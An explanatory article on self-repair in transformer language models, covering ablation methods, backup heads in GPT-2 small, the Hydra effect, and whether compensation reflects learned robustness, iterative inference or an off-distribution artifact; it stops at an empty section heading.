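# Transformer self-repair: a learned function or an artifact of off-distribution ablation?

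## Self-repair, ablation and how compensation is measured

Self-repair occurs in transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and similar systems. When a researcher disables one part of the network during a computation, later parts often change their output, and the prediction suffers less than expected. This matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what each part of a network does. Disabling a part and measuring the damage, called ablation, is a standard experiment in the field, as lesion studies are in neuroscience. Because of self-repair, ablating a part can do little damage even when that part contributes a lot in the intact network, so the damage can understate the part's importance.

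### The transformer as a running sum

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each position the network keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector begins as an encoding of its token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and describe layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

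Two kinds of component write to the stream, attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head gives a weight to each earlier position, collects information from the positions with the most weight, and adds it at the current one. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own term to the sum. MLP layers are blocks of artificial neurons that work on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model in which researchers first saw self-repair, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads.

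After the last layer, the network normalises the stream by dividing it by a number proportional to its overall size, called the normalisation scale. In RMSNorm, this scale is the root mean square of the vector's entries; LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the entries' average. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the normalised vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so researchers often subtract the average logit before comparing logits.

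The useful consequence is that a logit splits into pieces. Let c₁, c₂, … cₙ be the vectors that the components have added at the final position, σ the normalisation scale, and w the direction that the unembedding matrix associates with a given token. Then, apart from constants,

logit = (c₁·w + c₂·w + … + cₙ·w) / σ

and every component has its own term. There is a catch, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, state explicitly: the sum is linear only while σ stays fixed. In reality σ depends on all the components together. Take one away and the size of the stream changes, which rescales the terms of all the others, although none of them has done anything different.

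### Three ways to remove a component

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for the output of a component such as an attention head, so an experimenter who wants to remove the component has to replace its output with something else. Researchers mostly use one of three replacements.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the simplest choice and needs no extra data, but, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to think zero is a neutral value for the network.

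Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some dataset. This removes whatever varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage, since it lets the experimenter isolate a narrow task and leave general grammar intact. But what the ablation removes also depends on the dataset. For example, an average over sentences that all end with a name will keep the information that a name comes next.

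Resample ablation runs the model on a different input, records the component's output there, and pastes it into the original run. A single replacement is noisy because the pasted output also carries information specific to the other input. McGrath and colleagues therefore inserted outputs from 15 alternative prompts, one at a time, and averaged the effects. Mean ablation instead averages the outputs first and inserts that average. In a nonlinear network the two methods can give different results, and the choice among all three replacements can change a result considerably.

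### Direct effect, total effect and the self-repair formula

A component affects the logit directly, by adding its own term through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that take its output as input. The direct effect is this term alone, c·w/σ, with every other component and the normalisation scale held at their values from the intact run. Only components at the final position can directly affect the next token, because information at earlier positions has to pass through an attention head to reach the final position. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it recompute.

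In a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a component was smaller than its direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a component takes away its own contribution and presumably also deprives later components of something they needed. They traced the discrepancy to later layers whose outputs changed in a direction that compensated for the loss, and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

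Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the discrepancy into a definition:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token from ablating a head, and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct effect. If no later component depended on the head and the normalisation scale stayed the same, the two changes would be equal and self-repair would be zero.

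In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. The experimenter replaces its output with the output from an unrelated piece of text, which will rarely favour the same token, so the direct effect drops to about zero and ΔDE is about −0.5. The logit would fall by 0.5 if nothing else changed, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes elsewhere in the network have added 0.3 to the logit.

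The formula gives a net figure, so the 0.3 could have come from several sources. One later head may have raised its contribution by 0.3, a later MLP layer may have stopped subtracting 0.3 from this token, or dozens of neurons may have changed slightly in both directions. Rushing and Nanda split the total into the changed direct effects of later heads, those of later MLP layers, and a remainder that they attribute to the final normalisation. A smaller σ in that normalisation enlarges every surviving term, so it counts as self-repair by this definition even if no component took over anything.

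The formula can also give a negative value. If the logit in the example had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, meaning that the ablation lowered the logit by more than the loss of the head's own term accounts for. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and distinguish it from self-repair. But for a head that normally lowers the correct logit, a negative value indicates compensation.

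Averages also hide large differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual heads of Pythia-410M (a small open model) token by token and found that the same head could be almost fully compensated on one token and hardly at all on the next. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the original effect, so removing a head that had been helping raised the logit. The measure also covers only a head's direct contribution. A head that only supplies information to other heads has a direct effect near zero, so the formula is of little use for determining whether anything replaced it.

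### The first case: backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small as the first known example of self-repair. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across it by accident in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while trying to explain, head by head, how the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (the indirect object) minus the logit of the wrong one (the subject). Across 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

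Their account of the mechanism has three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from John. The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. Wang and colleagues found three name movers, which they label 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). To check that these heads copy names in general, they simulated each head attending fully to a name and looked at which tokens it would promote. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to the correct name but lower its logit, and called them negative name movers.

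Since most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any, so they knocked out all three name movers together. They used mean ablation but took the averages from an unusual reference set, sentences on the same templates with three unrelated names in place of the original two, so that no name was the obvious answer. They computed a separate average for each template. This kept the grammatical information in a head's output but removed the identity of the name. They had also tried zero ablation but found its results noisy, which they thought might be because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset.

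Ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference by only about 5%, roughly 0.2 on an average of 3.56. If these heads were producing the logit difference, ablating them should have removed most of it.

After removing the name movers, the team again measured how strongly each remaining head influenced the output. Heads that had mattered only slightly before were now the main contributors. The team selected the eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a selection they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name mover heads. They then examined what these eight heads did in the intact model.

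Four of the backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already behaved much like name movers before the knockout. Two (10.2 and 11.9) attended about equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and favoured John. Head 9.7 attended to the second "John", but the main text describes a head that copies this name, while the appendix describes 9.7 as writing negatively. So "backup" fits what these heads did after the knockout better than what they did before it, since half of them were not doing the name movers' job on a smaller scale.

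Some of the recovered logit difference came from the two negative name movers rather than these eight heads. After the name movers were ablated, the negative name movers reduced the logit difference less, and head 10.7 even began to increase it.

These figures do not translate directly into Rushing and Nanda's formula. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between two names' logits, while the formula uses a single logit. They also measured influence with path patching, in which they replaced one head's output with its output from a three-name sentence, froze every other attention head, and let the MLP layers and normalisations recompute. Their "direct" effect therefore includes the effect of a head's output through the intervening MLP layers, which Rushing and Nanda's later definition excludes.

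Compensation is probably not specific to the one synthetic task and one small model of the IOI study, though that was a plausible explanation in 2022. McGrath and colleagues later saw it when they ablated whole layers of a much larger model on factual questions, and Rushing and Nanda saw it when they ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary training text. In both cases it was usually partial, well short of the near-complete recovery on the IOI sentences.

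### What "off-distribution" means for an internal state

Every ablation puts the network into a state the experimenter has constructed. An internal state is off-distribution if no ordinary input produces it. Training adjusts a network's weights using only the states that training examples produce. Those weights also determine how the network behaves in other states, but training never tests that behavior.

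An ablation can make a state abnormal by giving a single component an output it would not normally produce. McGrath and colleagues regard zero ablation as typically off-distribution unless the model was trained with layers randomly skipped. Mean ablation can have the same problem. If a head's outputs all lie on a ring, their mean lies in the middle, where there are no actual outputs. Resample ablation avoids this problem because it inserts a vector that the head produced on some real text.

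Even if each activation is ordinary on its own, the combination may still be abnormal. If we paste a name mover's output from a sentence about Anna and Tom into the run on Mary and John, the head writes "Anna" into a residual stream where everything earlier has encoded Mary and John. There may be no sentence that produces both. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablations in general may result in a set of activations that no input can produce.

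Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a geometrical example to show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They consider a network whose natural states fill a disc of radius r, including one state at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% beyond the edge. They prove that some combination of this kind falls outside the natural states for nearly every shape those states could form. The exception is a box aligned with the axes, where any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of another. The components of a language model are unlikely to be independent in that way, because they all respond to the same text.

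The effect of a mixed state on later layers is harder to predict. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of a replacement. It deletes the information the component carried, as the experimenter intended, but it also inserts information, which they call spoofing. The inserted information may lead the network to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with what the intact components carry and push later activations into a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson were concerned with the extra damage this causes, but their argument does not rule out the opposite effect. A later component that receives a mixture absent from training could also happen to raise the correct logit.

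An off-distribution state need not spoil an experiment. Grant and colleagues call the departure harmless if it lies in directions that the later computation ignores, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs never use. The two are hard to tell apart, especially when each neuron's activation is normal and only the combination is unnatural. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models hidden pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts, then tried to detect which interventions had produced the expected answer through one of them. Their detector measures how much the answer depends on neurons outside their usual range. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons left that range (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection). When every neuron stayed inside it, the score on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.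 A refinement that examines combinations of neurons closed part of the gap on some models but not others. This is a problem for resample ablation, which ensures only that the ablated component's own output is natural.

Researchers agree that later components compensate for ablated ones, but disagree about why. Training may have taught the network to tolerate the loss of parts. Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, which switches off random activations during training. Alternatively, the compensation may be a by-product of the abnormal state that ablation creates, or of components that training shaped for some other purpose.

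## The rival explanations and what each predicts

### Robustness as the thing training selected

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that dropout caused the compensation by optimising the model for "robustness to dysfunctional parts". They do not describe a mechanism, but one is easy to supply. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly making small changes to the weights that lower the prediction error on a batch of text. Suppose one head normally supplies "Mary" and a later head could supply it too. When dropout silences the earlier head, the later one lowers the error, so gradient descent strengthens it. The error is lower still if the later head contributes only when the earlier one is missing, because the two then never overshoot together. Training would therefore produce a later head that looks much like a backup head.

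Standard dropout zeroes scattered activations, whereas Wang and colleagues removed three whole heads. But some training setups also apply dropout to attention weights, and then a head that puts nearly all its weight on one name loses nearly all its output whenever dropout zeroes that weight. At a dropout rate of 10%, three such heads would fail together in about one in a thousand predictions. A training run includes billions of predictions, so there would still be plenty of these cases for gradient descent to act on.

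McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout and concluded that the dropout hypothesis was wrong. Strictly, their result shows that dropout is not necessary, but it leaves open whether dropout contributes to the effect. The effect protects the model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use, so the parameters that implement it seem wasted. Drawing on the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's distinction between what a trait is for and how it develops, they suggested that the benefit might lie in training alone. If gradient descent occasionally broke a component, the damage would act as a "natural dropout", and a network that tolerated broken layers would do better.

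They label this a conjecture, and it has a gap. Gradient descent lowers the error on the current batch and does not reward robustness to future failures. A backup could therefore develop only while the original component was failing, and it would have to keep its ability after the original recovered. That could happen if components fail often enough, or if the backup has another function that training maintains. In the second case, though, that other function would explain most of the self-repair.

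### Tolerance without compensation

An older idea from image recognition accounts for robustness without any failures during training. Transformers share their running sum with a wider class called residual networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed viewing such a network as a collection of paths. With an input x and two layers f₁ and f₂, the output is

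y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

and information can skip both layers, pass through either one, or pass through both. Each further layer doubles the number of paths, so n layers give 2ⁿ of them, and deleting a layer leaves half.

Veit and colleagues trained a network with 54 such blocks to classify small images, then deleted blocks one at a time. Most deletions had no noticeable effect. The error rate was still only about 20% after they deleted 10 blocks, and it rose smoothly as they deleted more. By contrast, deleting any layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design with no running sum, reduced accuracy to chance. The team had not used stochastic depth, a training method that drops whole layers at random, so the residual network had not learned its tolerance by training with layers missing. They concluded that the paths depend only weakly on one another, like separate models whose predictions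 are averaged.

The ensemble view is relevant to why ablation does so little damage, but it does not explain self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it, in which later components change their output after an ablation. An ensemble tolerates the loss of a member because each member contributes little and the others behave as they did before. If a language model's components were independent in this way, self-repair would be zero.

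The view also needs qualifying because the ensemble may change during training. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) argue that it starts with mostly paths shorter than half the network's depth and becomes deeper as training goes on, and that scaling operations such as normalisation control this change. Deeper paths run through more layers in sequence, so the wiring alone is not enough to infer how independent a trained network's layers will be.

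### Two senses of "learned"

McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition, in a parenthesis, as a candidate explanation. A network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions if it gives them overlapping directions, but writing one feature then also writes a little of every feature that overlaps with it. McGrath and colleagues do not say how this interference would produce self-repair. One possible argument is that such a network benefits from components that correct interference. These components would be active on every ordinary input, and an ablation would produce a larger error of the same kind for them to correct. Alternatively, a component might subtract the interference caused by an earlier head's output. Ablating that head would remove both the interference and the subtraction, and if the interference had favoured the correct token, the loss of the subtraction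 would count as compensation.

Error correction of this sort would be learned and would make the model more robust, but training would not have selected it for coping with lost components. The question "is self-repair learned?" is therefore ambiguous. Nearly everything a trained network does is learned in the loose sense that its weights come from training. The narrower question is whether compensating for missing components lowered the training error and so shaped the weights. If it did, a network trained without any component failures should not compensate, but if training shaped the same components for another purpose, the network should compensate anyway.

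Gradient descent gives a weight a training signal only if changing that weight would change the error on some training example, so a component that never affects the output can't learn a useful skill. Any backup must therefore have affected the output at some point in training, either because the usual component had failed or because the backup was useful on other text. Wang and colleagues touch on the second possibility in a footnote. They think gradient descent is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts, but that parts are more likely to look redundant when researchers examine only a slice of the training data. For example, two heads may do the same thing on sentences about Mary and John but different things on other text.

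A backup is also hard to recognise without removing what it backs up. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on three standard measurements in the intact model: its activation, the sensitivity of the output to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. The two differ only once the primary components are removed. So a component with no apparent effect on a task may still be useful, and if it starts to compensate after an ablation, that does not show why it is able to.

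### Compensation as a side effect of ordinary work

The best-developed account of compensation as a side effect comes from an objection to the ensemble view. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) asked how a layer can keep working when a deletion changes its input. If every layer computed entirely new features from the previous layer's features, the layer after the deleted one would receive input it could not use, as apparently happens in VGG. They proposed that successive layers in a residual network refine estimates of the same features. If aₖ is the estimate of a feature after layer k and A is the value the estimates converge towards, then the average of aₖ − A over inputs should be zero at every layer, and its spread should shrink with depth. Deleting a layer then leaves the next one with a rougher version of its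 usual input.

Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network divided into four groups of layers. The average error was close to zero in the first three groups and the spread fell from layer to layer, but the last group underestimated the final values. This is evidence about image classifiers, and the researchers call their experiments preliminary.

Rushing and Nanda extend the idea to language models as the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and many components reduce its remaining error. In their example of name moving, an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying. The earliest head able to respond copies the name and probably also signals that the copying is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the original signal remains in the stream, and a later head with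 the same ability responds to it.

A toy calculation shows how much self-repair this can produce. Suppose the sentence supports a logit of 1 for "Mary", and each of four successive heads supplies 30% of whatever is still missing. In the intact model they contribute 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.10, for a total of 0.76. If the first head is ablated, the other three contribute 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15, for a total of 0.66. The logit falls by 0.10 although the ablated head had a direct effect of 0.30, so self-repair is 0.20, about two-thirds of the loss. This happens without any head having a special response to ablation. On this account, compensation should be partial, and greater when an earlier head is ablated, because more heads follow it. Halving the first head's output instead of removing it should produce half the compensation. Every compensating head should also contribute to the logit in the intact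 model.

A layer that reduces error on ordinary inputs can also respond usefully to states that training never produced, at least if those states stay near familiar ones. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) reports an experiment, again with an image classifier, in which the researchers applied the last block of a trained 110-layer network 20 extra times. Without scaling, this made the activations explode. When they scaled the block's output down, the extra passes improved accuracy by correcting borderline images.

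The hypothesis is unlikely to cover every component. Rushing and Nanda report what they call anecdotal evidence that induction heads (which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text) and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to undergo self-repair. They suggest that some tasks are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and that others are too complex or resource-intensive to repeat in several layers. Their arguments are also based on the behaviour of individual heads, which are only part of the network.

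Compensation can also arise when a later component normally cancels part of an earlier one's effect. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This is called anti-erasure, and it doesn't require another component to take over the lost task. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative name movers, which oppose earlier heads in this way, hedge the model's predictions. The training loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so training can favor a head that reduces confidence on ordinary text.

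Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition of this kind is the general explanation. They point out that an ordinary ablation tests only one altered value. It cannot distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to that signal. They therefore treat interventions as points on a scale, λ. For a model judging whether a statement is true, λ = 1 leaves an important upstream unit at its normal value, λ = 0 removes the part of its activation that separates true statements from false ones, and λ = −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. A downstream unit's contribution to the verdict should then follow a straight line:

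E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at λ = 0, and γ is a fixed number describing the coupling between the two units. When γ is negative, they call the downstream unit a counterweight. If own = 1 and γ = −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. A researcher running an ablation study would measure a compensation of 3 and might well describe the unit as newly recruited, even though the coupling existed before the ablation.

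If the response is linear in the signal, that counts against a switch but not, by itself, against learned robustness, because training with dropout could also produce a head that compensates in proportion to what is missing. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the response depends on the signal, but this doesn't explain why training produced that dependence.

### Compensation as an artifact

Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed self-repair was intentional on the model's part, but became more cautious after finding that the final normalisation accounted for some of it. They argue that training never taught models to respond coherently to the off-distribution states that ablations create, so the responses may be erratic, and researchers can easily mistake them for something purposeful. On this view, many reported cases could turn out to be uninteresting consequences of the intervention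 once someone works out the details, as they did for normalisation.

The normalisation case is simple enough to write down. Take a head with no later component after it, so that only the normalisation scale can respond. If the scale is σ before the ablation and σ′ after it, then

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

Subtracting ΔDE from the change in the logit gives self-repair of (σ/σ′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE). Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, ablation removes the head's entire direct effect of 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Self-repair is then 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, or 38% of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that σ tends to fall after ablation because a head that strongly raises the correct token's logit often writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream smaller. They estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's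 direct effect on average, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

The artifact view has trouble explaining the direction of self-repair that doesn't come from normalisation. If other components responded erratically to ablation, they should lower the correct logit about as often as they raise it. Compensation is noisy from token to token, but on average it favours the token that the ablated head favoured, so something must cause that bias. In normalisation, the cause is the shrinking residual stream. A defender of the artifact view would need to find a comparable cause for the other components. Rushing and Nanda do not claim to have one, and they say their results do not show that all self-repair is a by-product.

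They also say self-repair may be a by-product of "some other mechanism in the model", but that description fits both iterative inference and an abnormal response to a state that never occurs naturally. One way to separate the two is to test whether later heads also compensate when the early signal is naturally weak. Some sentences give only a faint hint of which name comes next, and the early heads contribute little. If later heads contribute more on those sentences, ablation reveals their ordinary behaviour. If they do so only under ablation, the abnormal state is the better explanation. Normalisation fits neither explanation neatly, because it performs its usual division but on a stream that the experimenter has made smaller.

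### Predictions

The predictions in the table are derived from the arguments above, because none of these explanations came with a full set. The table leaves out the ensemble view, which does not predict compensation.

| | Learned robustness | Side effect of learned computation | Artifact of an abnormal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in training | More compensation with dropout; natural dropout allows some without it | Compensation even without dropout | Compensation even without dropout |
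| Type of ablation | Strongest for losses like those in training | Depends on how much of the component's signal the replacement removes | Weaker when the resulting state is more natural |
| Component removed | Strongest where failures were frequent or costly in training | Only where later components share the task or oppose the output | Depends on the size of the disturbance, not on the component's role |
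| Size of the intervention | Gradual, or absent up to a threshold | Proportional, starting with small interventions | Slight within the normal range, irregular beyond it |
| Activity in the intact model | Compensating components may be silent | Compensating components are already active, here or on other text | No consistent link to ordinary activity |

Some of these predictions distinguish between the explanations less well than they appear to. Comparing models trained with and without dropout cannot rule out natural dropout, because both are trained by gradient descent. Testing it would require looking for components that break during training and for compensation that develops around the breaks.

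Stronger compensation under zero ablation would fit both the dropout hypothesis and the artifact view, because zero ablation is the replacement most like dropout and often the one that takes the network furthest from its normal states. A difference between mean and resample ablation would be easier to interpret, although these methods can also differ in how much information they remove.

Varying the ablated component gives a cleaner contrast, which Gong and colleagues frame as circuit identity against intervention severity. If two ablations disturb the output equally but only one brings in a particular set of later heads, the size of the disturbance cannot be the whole explanation. This result would fit both learned readings, but it would fit the artifact view only if the particular abnormal state matters as well as the size of the disturbance.

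A gradual response to interventions of increasing size is compatible with all three columns to some degree. A trained backup could respond gradually, and so does normalisation, since the scale changes smoothly as more of a head's output is removed. By contrast, a component that does nothing until the amount removed passes some threshold would fit a dedicated backup, or an abrupt change once the state leaves the normal range, but would be difficult to reconcile with a fixed coupling.

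Measuring a head's activity in the intact model comes closest to separating the two senses of "learned", but only if researchers also measure it on text outside the task where they found the compensation. A head that is inactive on IOI sentences may regularly copy names in other text, which would explain why it can copy them after an ablation. If a head were inactive on all ordinary text and still copied names after an ablation, that would be much stronger evidence that training selected it for repair.

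## Comparisons of models trained with and without dropout

Dropout is the easiest part of the learned-robustness account to test, because developers choose whether to use it. If dropout caused GPT-2 small to compensate for ablated name mover heads, models trained without it should compensate less, or not at all. Researchers have found compensation in several models trained without dropout. How much this counts against the dropout explanation depends on what dropout removes during training and on how else the models differ.

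### What dropout does to an attention head

During training, dropout zeroes a random fraction p of some set of activations and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average activation the same. At p = 0.1, the surviving activations grow by about 11%.

The effect of dropout on an attention head depends on where it is applied. Residual dropout zeroes individual coordinates of the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, that vector has 768 coordinates, so a dropout rate of 0.1 zeroes about 77 of them. If a head's direct effect on "Mary" comes equally from all 768, it typically changes by about 1%. The change can exceed 10% if positive and negative coordinates mostly cancel, but even then most of the effect usually remains. Residual dropout therefore makes every head's output somewhat noisy but almost never removes it entirely.

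Dropout on attention weights is much harsher, because it can remove a head's entire weight on a name. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. When dropout removes that weight, the head still writes what it read from other positions, but it no longer copies "Mary". At p = 0.1, this happens to any given name mover in about one in ten training predictions.

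GPT-2 was very probably trained with dropout. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation for a widely used implementation of the model, lists a default dropout rate of 0.1 for attention weights, layer outputs and embeddings. It says these defaults give a configuration similar to the released model's, but it does not record how OpenAI trained the model. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) also gives a rate of 0.1 for GPT-2.

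At that rate, at least one of the three name movers would lose the name in 27% of training predictions, and all three would in 0.1%. If dropout trained the backup heads, it did so far more often with one name mover missing than with all three missing, as in Wang and colleagues' knockout. A head that responds in proportion to the missing signal could compensate in both cases, so the good recovery after the triple knockout is not evidence against the dropout explanation. But a backup head that dropout trained should compensate at least as well when only one name mover is missing.

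A toy calculation illustrates the argument that dropout favours a backup head that acts only when another head fails. Suppose the correct output is 1, the penalty is the squared error, and dropout silences each head independently with probability 0.1. One head alone has an average penalty of 0.100. Two heads that always supply equal amounts do best at about 0.53 each, for an average penalty of 0.053. If the first head supplies 1 and the second supplies 1 only when the first is silent, the output is wrong only when both are silent, and the average penalty falls to 0.010. Without dropout, all three arrangements can reach a penalty of zero, so the penalty does not favour any of them.

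Only the last arrangement produces self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's sense. Two heads that always supply the same amount make the model more tolerant of losing one, but neither responds when the other is missing. Such heads may also be easier to learn, since neither has to detect the other's output. They fit the original rationale for dropout, which Liu and colleagues summarise as reducing co-adaptation, meaning features that work only in combination with particular other features. A backup head that compensates only when another head fails is itself co-adapted to that head. So dropout could plausibly increase self-repair, or it could produce independent duplicates and leave self-repair unchanged.

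### Compensation in a model trained without dropout

McGrath and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against dropout as the sole cause of self-repair. They studied a Chinchilla-family model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained without dropout, stochastic depth or any other method that drops layers. They tested it on Counterfact, a collection of factual statements built to evaluate model editing. Each prompt stops just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

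For each of 1,209 prompts, they ablated every attention layer in turn, and separately every MLP layer, always at the final position. They then followed the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. To measure the response, they added up the changes in what the later layers contributed:

compensation = Σ ΔDE(later attention layers) + Σ ΔDE(later MLP layers)

Here ΔDE is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before it. The formula has no separate term for the final normalisation, unlike Rushing and Nanda's later breakdown.

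In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, removing an influential attention layer such as layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the favoured token's logit and now lowered it less. The researchers call these examples largely anecdotal, so they then measured every layer on the whole dataset.

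Across the dataset, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. The researchers also fitted a straight line relating each layer's direct effect to the compensation that followed its removal. The slope, which is the compensation per unit of direct effect lost, was below one for every layer past layer 13, so compensation in the later part of the network was incomplete on average. Removing the earliest layers did great damage although they had almost no direct effect, so this measure is of little use for them.

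The fit was closest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the damage was repaired. A response that restored only a tenth of every loss could score just as high. Changes in attention played a considerably larger part in the earlier layers, but by layer 22 the MLP response had become the better predictor. At layer 23, almost the whole response came from MLP layers that suppressed the token less.

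This weakens the link between the 92% figure and the dropout hypothesis, which Wang and colleagues proposed to explain heads that take over from other heads, not anti-erasure. The growth of layer 20 in the examples and the attention response at earlier layers are more relevant, and they show that later attention can take on a larger role in a model trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers without examining the heads inside them, so it is unclear whether individual heads in their model behaved like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

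### Pythia and the other model families

The Pythia models, which were trained without dropout according to *Copy Suppression*, help fill this gap. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in three of them when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. Self-repair in models trained without dropout therefore also occurs after the removal of attention heads, the kind of component Wang and colleagues removed, and it does not depend on factual prompts.

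| Model | Dropout in training | Basis for the setting | Where researchers saw compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.1, very probably including attention weights | Hugging Face's defaults; Liu and colleagues | Name movers on IOI sentences; single heads on ordinary text |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.1 | Liu and colleagues, for GPT-2 in general | Single heads on ordinary text |
| Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B | None | *Copy Suppression* | Single heads on ordinary text |
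| Chinchilla-family 7B | None, and no layer dropping | McGrath and colleagues | Whole layers on factual prompts |
| Llama-7B | None reported | Liu and colleagues | Single heads on ordinary text |

The Llama entry is weaker evidence than the two above it. Liu and colleagues say that the Llama developers do not report any dropout, but developers can use a setting without reporting it. The Chinchilla-family model and Pythia are enough to make the case against dropout as a necessary cause of self-repair, even without Llama.

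*Copy Suppression* examines heads, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers, that lower the logit of a token that earlier components already predict. It also reports such heads in Pythia, but their behaviour is weaker than in GPT-2. A supporter of the dropout hypothesis could argue from this difference that dropout plays a partial role by strengthening this form of compensation.

But GPT-2 also ties its embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, while Pythia does not. *Copy Suppression* suggests that tied embeddings could encourage suppression. With a shared matrix, the current token's encoding tends to raise that token's own logit, which favors predicting an immediate repeat, and a suppressing head could correct this. The strongest suppressing heads the paper reports are in GPT-2 small and a set of GPT models from Stanford, all of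 which have tied embeddings. The paper presents this explanation as one of several speculative theories and notes that it cannot explain why Pythia has suppressing heads at all. Tied embeddings could still explain the difference in strength, even if dropout played no role.

GPT-2 and Pythia also arrange their layers differently, which directly affects the amount of self-repair. In GPT-2, each layer's attention heads write to the residual stream before its MLP layer reads from it, so the MLP can respond when a head is removed. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel from the same input. Only the final normalisation can therefore compensate for a head in Pythia's last layer, while in GPT-2 the last MLP layer can also compensate. A difference in average self-repair between the two families would partly reflect this arrangement. The models were also trained on different data,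 GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text and Pythia on the Pile, which contains about 800 gigabytes.

### What the evidence rules out

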